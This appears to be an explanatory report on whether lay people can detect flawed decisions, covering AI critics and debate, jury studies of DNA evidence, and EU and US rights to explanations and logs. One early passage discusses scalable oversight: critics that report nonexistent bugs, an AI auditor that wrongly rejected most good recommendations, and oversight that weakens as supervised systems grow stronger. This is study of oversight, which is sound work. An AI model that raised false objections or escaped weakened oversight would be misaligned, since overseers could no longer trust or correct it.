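An AI critic lists possible flaws in a piece of work, and no second model defends it. In 2022, William Saunders and others at OpenAI found that such critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, Nat McAleese and others at OpenAI trained a critic to find bugs in computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with the critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone.

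Those reviewers could read code, so they had a chance of recognising a false alarm, which a lay reader often would not have. The most susceptible AI auditor in Chen and colleagues' study rejected up to 96% of the good recommendations, so a claimant who relied on it would dispute almost every decision.

Because most decisions are right, even a much better critic could raise mostly false alarms. If 50 of an agency's 1,000 decisions are wrong, and the critic objects to 90% of the wrong decisions and 20% of the right ones, fewer than one in five of its objections would be right.

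A critic told to argue against every decision would object to all 1,000. The reader would learn nothing from the fact that it objected, so she would have to judge the content of each objection. An objection such as "The agency did not consider your payroll records" is useful because the agency can confirm or deny it, whereas a lay reader has no way to check "The model may be poorly calibrated."

Some researchers use critics mainly to train other models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, and its verdict becomes a training signal. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which four kinds of oversight, including debate, all worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

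### An experiment with real decision records

To find out whether debate gives lay readers discernment, researchers could collect real decisions that independent investigators have since examined thoroughly. Some would be sound, some would contain errors and some would involve misconduct. Lay people would then read the records under one of four conditions:

- the record alone, with extra reading time
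- the record and a single AI adviser who defends the decision
- the record and an AI critic
- the record and a debate between two AI models.

The first group needs extra time because a debate also makes people spend longer on a case. The researchers would vary which side speaks first within each case. In half of the debates, software would check every quotation against the record, to show how much of any benefit comes from trustworthy quotations.

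Participants could accept or dispute each decision. The researchers would calculate d′ from the shares of flawed and sound decisions disputed, to separate the ability to tell flawed decisions from sound ones from general scepticism. Each group would need to make about 390 independent judgements of flawed records for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of flawed decisions disputed.

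Some of the records should contain no trace of the flaw, as in Leila's case. Debate cannot help people find the flaw in these cases unless a debater has other evidence. If people still became more confident that the decisions were right, the debate would have misled them.

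## Do group discussion, training or professional experience help?

Group discussion makes people slightly better at recalling scientific evidence, but it can also spread mistakes. In the most detailed experiment, it did not help jurors with the statistics. Notebooks and checklists have had small effects. Judges and programmers make many of the same mistakes as lay people, although specialist knowledge helps with some faults. Studies of real juries are more encouraging than the experiments, but they cannot show how often juries are right.

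### Sixty juries and two hairs

For *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension* (2004), Dann, Hans and Kaye recruited 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Wilmington, Delaware, and formed them into 60 juries of eight. Each jury watched a videotaped bank robbery trial. Police had found two hairs in the hood of a sweatshirt the robber threw away, and the mitochondrial DNA in the hairs matched the defendant's. People inherit mitochondrial DNA only from their mothers and share it with everyone in the same maternal line, so it identifies a person much less precisely than the DNA laboratories usually test.

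The prosecution's expert calculated that 6 men in the area would match, and the defence's expert calculated 57. Jurors answered the same questions before and after they deliberated.

| Statement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A match is the same sequence in two samples (true) | 59% | 66% |
| Analysts compare about 600 base pairs (true) | 58% | 68% |
| Mitochondrial DNA comes from both parents (false) | 84% | 89% |
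| The evidence excludes at least 99% of people as the source (true) | 69% | 69% |
| The evidence is irrelevant because many others could be the source (false) | 51% | 51% |
| The evidence shows about a 1% chance that someone else committed the crime (false) | 43% | 32% |

After deliberation, the average score rose from 5.6 to 5.8 on a scale of eight items, most of them factual. When the researchers added two items about probability, deliberation no longer improved the overall score.

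The statement in the last row of the table tests for the prosecutor's fallacy. Even the prosecution's expert thought that six local men would match, so the DNA alone could not have reduced the chance that someone else was guilty to 1%. More jurors failed to reject the statement after talking to each other than before. Dann and colleagues point out that a juror who found the other evidence persuasive could arrive at about 1% without any fallacy, so some of these answers may reflect jurors' views of the whole case.

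All 60 juries deliberated, so nobody answered the questions twice without a discussion in between. Some of the small improvement in factual knowledge could therefore have come from practice or extra time to think.

Transcripts of the discussions show that a group can correct one mistake and pass on another. The defendant had mentioned a half-brother on his father's side. *Science in the Jury Box* (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2007) found that all but three juries discussed this half-brother, usually to rule him out. One juror explained that "his brother's out of the question because he wasn't maternal." Afterwards, 90% of jurors gave the right answer about such a brother, although neither the lawyers nor the experts had discussed him.

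The juries had more trouble with heteroplasmy, a condition in which one person's mitochondrial DNA varies slightly. Because of it, analysts do not rule a man out when his sample differs from the hair at a single point. The defence's expert therefore counted near matches as well as exact ones to reach her figure of 57 men. The prosecutor argued that this did not matter because the defendant did not have the condition. About two-thirds of jurors correctly rejected his argument on the questionnaire, but in several juries someone repeated it and others agreed.

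Hans reports that jurors with less formal education improved more, but this may be partly because they had more room to improve. Before deliberating, 62 jurors had already answered all eight items correctly and could not score higher. People who do badly on a test also tend to do somewhat better the second time, whatever happens in between. Education still had a stronger effect on scores than deliberation did.

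Australian researchers are less optimistic. *Enhancing fairness in DNA jury trials*, a summary of the experiment with the DNA tutorial, states that deliberation has "proved inadequate" and cites two earlier studies. In one, Mark Findlay interviewed jurors from six criminal trials in New South Wales, and jurors who admitted struggling with the DNA evidence had convicted anyway. However, the study relied on jurors' own accounts of their understanding, and a juror who did not understand the DNA evidence might have had other good reasons to convict. The American and Australian findings are compatible, because an improvement of a fifth of a question could easily leave jurors with an inadequate understanding.

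### How jurors persuade each other

A group can also do better than its average member if those who understand the evidence persuade the rest. *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) tested this with 32 juries of six students. Each jury heard a recorded trial in which a man blamed industrial chemicals for his cancer. One expert had done a sound study on rats. The other's rat study had no control group, used unrealistic doses and had not been peer reviewed.

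In every version, the lawyers questioned both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. Half the juries also heard a lawyer expose the flaws in the weaker study. Jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6, and the table shows the sound expert's average rating minus the flawed expert's.

| Cross-examination of the flawed expert | Before discussion | After discussion |
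|---|---|---|
| Credentials, fees and past testimony only | −0.24 | 0.40 |
| The study's flaws as well | 0.07 | 1.55 |

Discussion helped both groups of jurors tell the sound expert from the flawed one, but it helped more than twice as much when jurors had heard what was wrong with the study. Their rating of the flawed expert fell and their rating of the sound expert rose, so they became more discerning, unlike the jurors in earlier experiments who doubted every expert after hearing an opposing one.

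The results for verdicts are less clear. Salerno and colleagues conclude that discussion improved verdicts only when the lawyer had exposed the flaws. Without that help, students who did not enjoy difficult thinking seemed to become less accurate as they talked, though this could be due to chance. However, average confidence in the right verdict rose by about 1.2 points on a 22-point scale in both groups. Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict the sound study supported. The other 19 chose the opposite verdict or could not agree.

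Of the students' 1,642 comments about the experts, 80% concerned the content of the testimony and 14% concerned things like credentials and fees. Surprisingly, juries that talked more about credentials and fees were more likely to reach the right verdict. Salerno and colleagues found that such comments made jurors more persuasive if they already favoured the sound expert and had heard the flaws exposed. Some people may follow an argument about control groups only when it comes with a simpler reason to trust the expert.

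Relying on this effect would be a mistake. The two experts had similar credentials, so comments about them contained no information about which study was better. The link with verdicts was also barely statistically significant.

### Discussing an AI system

*Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) compared people who examined an AI system alone with people who did so in groups. The system was an algorithm that Austria's public employment agency had planned to use to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. The 43 participants had no technical knowledge of AI. Twelve worked alone, and the others formed eight groups of three to five. Two of the groups consisted mainly of people looking for work.

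Participants could choose from 36 printed cards, each answering one question about the system, such as who operated it. They then answered four questions about a fictional job-seeker called Harald, including how the system would classify him, whether he could correct his data and whether he could appeal. They also decided whether the agency should use the system.

People working alone studied the explanations in more depth and did better on the questions about Harald. Groups were better at exchanging views and finding arguments for and against the system. This suggests that a claimant might do best to read her own file alone first, while discussion would help a public meeting consider whether to adopt a system. But the comparison was small, and individuals had 20 minutes for the questions while groups had 15, which could explain some of the difference in their answers.

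### Notebooks, questions and checklists

The Delaware experiment also tested four aids. Some jurors could take notes, some could send questions to a DNA expert, some received a checklist, and some received a notebook with the experts' slides, a glossary and the checklist. Ten juries worked under each of these conditions:

| Aids available | Score before deliberation, out of 8 | Score after |
|---|---|---|
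| None | 5.60 | 5.77 |
| Notes | 5.60 | 5.44 |
| Notes and questions | 5.51 | 5.73 |
| Notes and checklist | 5.58 | 5.90 |
| Notes and notebook | 5.88 | 6.00 |
| All four | 5.60 | 6.14 |

No group did significantly better than the juries with no aids. The groups with a checklist, a notebook or all four aids outperformed the group that could only take notes, but partly because the note-takers' scores had fallen. Jurors who said they had used the checklist or notebook also scored higher than those who had not, even after the researchers allowed for education. This may be because more careful jurors were more likely to use them.

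Jurors liked all four aids much more than these results justify. About two-thirds of note-takers said their notes had helped them remember the evidence, but the notes had no measurable effect on understanding. Notes may help jurors remember evidence in a real trial lasting several days, but this one lasted an afternoon or less.

Only 22% of the jurors who were allowed to ask questions submitted one, and they had taken more mathematics and science courses than the jurors who did not. Most of those who did not ask said they had no need to, while a few said they did not understand the material well enough. An agency that offers to answer claimants' questions may therefore hear mainly from those who already understand its letters best.

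The checklist led jurors through the evidence one step at a time. The National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005) reproduces it. The first question is whether the robber probably wore the sweatshirt, because the hairs could help identify him only if he did. The next questions are whether the laboratory read the samples correctly, whether the samples matched and which expert's calculation was right. Near the end, jurors write down how many local men could have left the hairs.

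This is a sensible order, and the question about the number of men should discourage the prosecutor's fallacy. But most jurors only looked over the checklist. Two of the 20 juries given the checklist tried to work through it together, and both gave up about halfway. A form that required an answer at each step might have worked better, but the experiment did not test one.

Instructions from a judge are easier to provide, but they may achieve even less. In 2003, the Australian Law Reform Commission recommended a model instruction on DNA evidence for judges to use. According to *Enhancing fairness in DNA jury trials*, a controlled experiment found that this instruction did not work. Longer teaching, such as the Australian tutorial, has done better. Hans describes a small study in which an American court video about patents greatly increased people's knowledge of the subject. Some patent lawyers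 objected that the video favoured the patent office, and people could make a similar complaint about a lesson on an AI system written by the agency that uses it.

### Why real juries look better

The Arizona researchers who counted jurors' questions to experts also watched videos of the juries deliberating in real cases with money at stake. Shari Seidman Diamond, who led the study, found that the jurors who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence. Salerno and colleagues hoped to see the same thing in their experiment.

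Richard Lempert examined 13 complex trials that other scholars or journalists had studied closely. The trials involved subjects such as contaminated groundwater, asbestos and junk bonds. He rated 11 of the verdicts as highly or moderately defensible and two as hard to defend. He attributed the problems in the weaker cases mainly to lawyers and judges.

In the asbestos trial, for example, several workers had different degrees of lung disease. Their expert testified that the disease gets worse over time, and the jury awarded damages as if every worker would become as ill as the sickest one. The defence had not called anyone to explain that the disease varies from person to person. In the groundwater trial, the jury asked what a question on the verdict form meant, received a confusing answer and then gave inconsistent responses. Neither jury could have fixed the problem by reading the evidence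 more carefully.

Judges also usually agree with juries. In a survey by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, published in 1966, the judge would have reached the same verdict as the jury in 78% of both civil and criminal trials. When they disagreed in criminal trials, the judge was usually the one who would have convicted. Most disagreements arose when the evidence could support either verdict.

These findings are more reassuring than those from the laboratory studies, partly because they measure an easier task. In a mock jury study, the flaw is often the only difference between two versions of a case, whereas a juror in a real trial can miss the flaw and still reach the right verdict because of the other evidence. Experimenters also tend to write evenly balanced cases, because the flaw wouldn't change anyone's verdict if the answer were obvious. Dann and colleagues deliberately made the rest of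 their robbery evidence ambiguous, and 14 of their 60 juries failed to reach a verdict.

Agreement between judges and juries is weaker evidence that jurors understand cases than it looks, because some agreement would occur by chance. Suppose a judge and a jury each convict in 80% of trials but choose which defendants to convict independently of each other. They would both convict in 64% of trials and both acquit in 4%, so they would agree in 68% of trials even if neither understood the case. The real figure is 78%, which is 10 percentage points higher.

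Judges also hear the same witnesses as the jury. If an arson expert relies on burn patterns that prove nothing, as in the Willingham case, the judge and jury may agree because the expert misled them both. Few judges have the training to notice. Hans cites research finding that only about 7% of American federal judges had majored in science or technology. Lempert's ratings do not solve this problem, because a verdict can be defensible on the evidence the jury heard and still be wrong.

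### Judges and other professionals

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by testing professionals on evidence with known flaws. *Expert Evidence* describes a survey in which judges were as likely to admit flawed research as sound research. Mock jurors did give lower ratings to a study with no control group. However, the tasks were different, because the judges were deciding whether a jury should hear the evidence at all.

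Judges are also susceptible to wishful thinking. In a 1999 study that Hans cites, law students and state court judges rated research about the death penalty more highly when its results suited their own views. Knowing more science does not necessarily prevent this. In another study Hans describes, people with greater scientific literacy were more biased when assessing information about climate change.

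More recent experiments suggest that expertise helps in some tasks but not others. People with doctorates gave more credit to replications and meta-analyses than lay people did. Skilled programmers fixed more hidden defects than beginners, but still missed many. Technology workers caught only about half of web agents' wrong answers.

### How much of the difficulty is peculiar to lay people?

Lack of knowledge is a disadvantage. Education was the best predictor of how well the Delaware jurors understood the DNA evidence, and someone who cannot read code has little chance of finding a fault in it. A lesson, a glossary or a knowledgeable friend could reduce this disadvantage for some records.

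But professionals share several of the other difficulties. They miss flaws in research methods, favour results that suit their views and accept wrong answers from AI agents. An agency should therefore not treat review by a trained official as proof that a decision is sound. Hardly any of these studies gave lay people and professionals the same task, so they cannot show what fraction of the errors comes from being a lay person.

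Training also cannot supply a fact that is missing from the record, such as Maria's journey home through Dublin.

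## Do legal rights to explanations and records give people what they need?

Under European and American law, people can get the main reasons for an automated decision and much of the personal data behind it, which is often enough to reveal a factual error. Neither body of law gives them error rates or comparable cases, so these rights are much less useful against a biased model or a dishonest organisation. The EU's AI Act will require logs from many AI systems from December 2027, but it does not give the people affected a right to see them.

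### The ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in court papers as CK. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's creditworthiness. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was in fact good.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to a copy of their personal data. If a decision with serious effects rests solely on automated processing, they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not given this information to a woman identified as CK. Vienna's city council was responsible for enforcing the ruling, but the dispute over what information the company still had to give her reached the Court of Justice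 of the European Union.

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided the case, C-203/22, in February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision". The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of her data it used and how. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the Court did not think handing over the algorithm would be enough. It suggested that a company could instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

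The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation. A bank that used Leila's nationality and told her only about her income would break the law, but she could not tell from the letter.

The duty to explain applies only to "solely" automated decisions, which also leaves a gap. In an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be the decision if the lender gives it a determining role. A bank therefore cannot avoid the duty by having an employee sign off on whatever outcome the score implies. But an agency whose staff actually weigh each case could argue that it doesn't have to explain the software's logic.

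The right to a copy of one's data has no such condition and can sometimes help expose misconduct. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the Court held that a customer could find out when and why the bank's staff had looked at his data, though not normally who had done so. A claimant could use this right to ask whether officials had opened her medical file, but she would have to trust that the agency had recorded every access and was answering truthfully.

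### A new right with an uncertain start

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. High-risk uses under the Act include credit scoring, recruitment and decisions about public benefits. A person can demand an explanation of such a decision if it has legal or similarly serious effects on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 86*, requires the explanation to cover the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

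The right in Article 86 applies even when a decision is not solely automated. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, having a human reviewer likewise does not stop a system from being classified as high-risk. However, Article 86 applies only where no other EU law gives the same right. In its scholarly opinion on the article, AlgoSoc expects it to have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

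It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the Act's rules on high-risk AI, including those that classify systems as high-risk, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It did not postpone Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. A claimant could argue that the article can already be used because it refers directly to the Act's existing list of high-risk uses. A bank could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027.

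Another part of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the bank's argument some support. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules start, the Act will apply to the companies that make and use it only if its design changes significantly after that date. On that wording, a bank that kept its old scoring model unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities, however, must make their older systems comply by August 2030.

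Borrowers may be better served by a revised EU directive on consumer credit, which SmarterArticles describes. Its rules were due to apply through national law from 20 November 2026. When a lender's assessment involves automated processing, even if a person also takes part, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation and a human review.

| Right or duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR access to data and to the logic of automated decisions | In force |
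| EU consumer credit directive: explanation and human review | Due to apply since 20 November 2026, through national law |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation | Applies on paper since 2 August 2026, but may not be usable before December 2027 |
| AI Act: logs for uses such as credit scoring | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| US federal law: reasons for refusing credit | In force |
| California: access to information about automated decisions | Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply |

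The GDPR itself may change. Kowalski reports that proposed amendments were still under negotiation in August 2026.

### Who may read the logs?

The AI Act's logging rules serve the people who supervise AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must record events that help identify risks and monitor how it operates. For certain biometric systems, the logs must also include at least the times of use, the data that produced a match and the people who verified it. The Act has no such list for credit scoring, so a lawful log might not contain everything needed to reconstruct Dana's refusal.

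The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and to tell people when such a system is helping to make decisions about them. Six months may be too short for someone who learns of a mistake late. For example, people received Robodebt letters about income they had earned years earlier.

The Act provides for these readers:

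- The organisation that uses the system has the logs under its control.
- A competent authority can ask the system's provider for any logs the provider controls, but must give reasons and treat them as confidential (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 21*).
- A public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body, can get documents through the authority that supervises AI systems, if it needs them for its work.

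The affected person is not on the list. She could still use the GDPR to request any of her personal data in a log, but she would not get the whole log or anyone else's results.

### Reasons for refusing credit in America

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of a completed application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the act, does not let a lender say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

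According to the official commentary on Regulation B, listing more than four reasons in these notices is unlikely to help the applicant, and a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The lender can write "length of residence", for example, without adding that she had lived at her address for too short a time.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender relies on a credit agency's report. The lender must name the agency, and the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute anything in it. The agency must then investigate, usually within 30 days.

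California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 that let people ask how a business used automated technology to make a significant decision about them. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses can withhold trade secrets. Lending counts as a significant decision, but the underlying privacy law exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law. The rules may therefore do little for someone refused a bank loan, although they could help someone refused a job.

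### Dana's loan under each law

Dana's bank refused her a loan because its file contained three missed payments that belonged to someone with a similar name. This is what she could expect to learn if the bank obeyed the law:

| What a check needs | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | US federal credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data used | A copy of her data, and which of it the bank used | Only as part of the decision's main elements | Her credit report, if the bank used one |
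| The rule or main factors | How the bank used her data, but not the full algorithm | The AI system's role and the main elements | The main reasons, usually no more than four |
| Error rates | No clear right | No clear right | No |
| Comparable cases | No | No | No |
| A record from someone other than the bank | Data held by the credit agency | No | The credit agency's report |

In Europe, a copy of her data would show the missed payments, and she would recognise the mistake at once. In America, the notice might give "delinquent credit obligations" as a reason. That would make her suspicious, and the free report would then show the payments. The American notice may even work better for this kind of error, because she would receive it without having to know about a right of access.

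The credit agency's report is only partly independent. The agency has no stake in this refusal, but it may have caused the error by mixing up two people's files.

None of these rights would help Dana much if the missed payments were hers but the model gave them too much weight. She would need figures for many borrowers to find out whether people with three missed payments usually repay their loans. Leila would also need to see similar cases.

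BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, argues that Article 86 explanations should meet a higher standard and enable people to recognise breaches of the law, including biased data or a lack of human oversight. This follows from the Court's view that an explanation must let a person challenge the decision. But BEUC's proposal still relies on the organisation to report its own failings, and a bank with biased data may not know about the bias or may choose to hide it.

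### Do people find errors when they see the data?

There is very little evidence on whether real notices help people find errors. HMRC did not test its 14-page letter on anyone, and a lender can comply with Regulation B without checking whether applicants understand its notices.

The most relevant evidence concerns credit reports. In a 2012 US Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 consumers went through their own reports with a trained helper. About a quarter found at least one error that could affect their credit score. After disputing errors, about a fifth of all participants got at least one report changed, and about one in eight saw their score change.

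These results are much better than those of most experiments with AI explanations, probably because people were checking facts about their own lives. But the study did not measure how many errors they missed. It also gave them a helper and a reason to look, which most people who receive a refusal don't have. The study shows what people can do with their own data and some help, and a notice with four short reasons offers much less.

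### Trade secrets, gaming and overload

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. A competitor could copy a scoring model if the weights were public, and a fraudster who knew what triggers a check could avoid it. A full record may also contain other people's data.

Under the Court's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to an authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* (Antunes, 2025) concludes that laws and practices that treat secrecy as an automatic reason to refuse access need to be revised.

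The strength of the case for secrecy depends on the information. Telling Dana that the bank counted three missed payments reveals almost nothing about how its model works. Publishing the share of refused applicants later found to be creditworthy would not help a competitor copy the model either, although the bank would first have to collect that figure. Secrecy is easier to justify for exact weights and for the thresholds in a fraud check, but an agency can still tell someone which fact about her triggered the check without publishing the threshold.

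Too much information can also overwhelm people. Few would read thousands of log entries, and jurors made little use of a seemingly helpful checklist. This risk is a reason to choose carefully what goes on the first page, but it does not justify withholding the rest from someone who asks for it. A letter could begin with the few facts that decided the case and explain how to get the full record.

A reason is almost impossible to test without data or a comparison. If a bank tells an applicant "Your income is too low", the cause could be a fair rule, a biased rule or a typing error. The applicant could spot the typing error by seeing the income figure the bank used, but could detect the biased rule only by seeing other people's results.

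### Giving the full record to someone else

One way to meet both concerns is to give the full record to a person who can understand it and keep it confidential.

| Who gets the record | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator | Can compare many cases and demand documents | Acts for the public, and may never look at this case |
| An expert appointed by a court | Can test the model and is independent of both sides | Someone must first bring a case and pay for it |
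| An advocate for the person | Can combine the record with what she knows | Needs funding and a legal right to see the record |

A regulator or court expert could test the bank's model for the bias Leila cannot detect from her letter. But neither would know that Dana had never missed a payment unless they asked her. In the Post Office litigation, the claimants' expert could use Fujitsu's error log partly because sub-postmasters had described what went wrong in their branches.

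Confidentiality can also make an explanation much less useful to the person it is meant to help. If a court reads the bank's explanation and lets her see only part of it, she cannot point out a mistake in the rest. An advocate who has promised to keep the bank's model secret could still ask her about her own data, and confidentiality rules should at least allow this.

The EU's arrangements favour regulators and are incomplete. FPF reports that several member states had yet to appoint authorities to supervise certain AI systems. BEUC wants explanations to lead to complaints, but where there is no authority, nobody can receive those complaints.

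Cost is the biggest obstacle for individual advocates. CK's case took years of litigation over a contract worth €10 a month, and hardly anyone would pay an expert to examine the refusal of such a small contract. Consumer organisations can spread the cost over many similar cases and compare them. Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws they can enforce through collective lawsuits, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives 27 July 2026 as the date from which Article 110 applies. The organisations would still need the records, but the Act's logging rules do not give them access.
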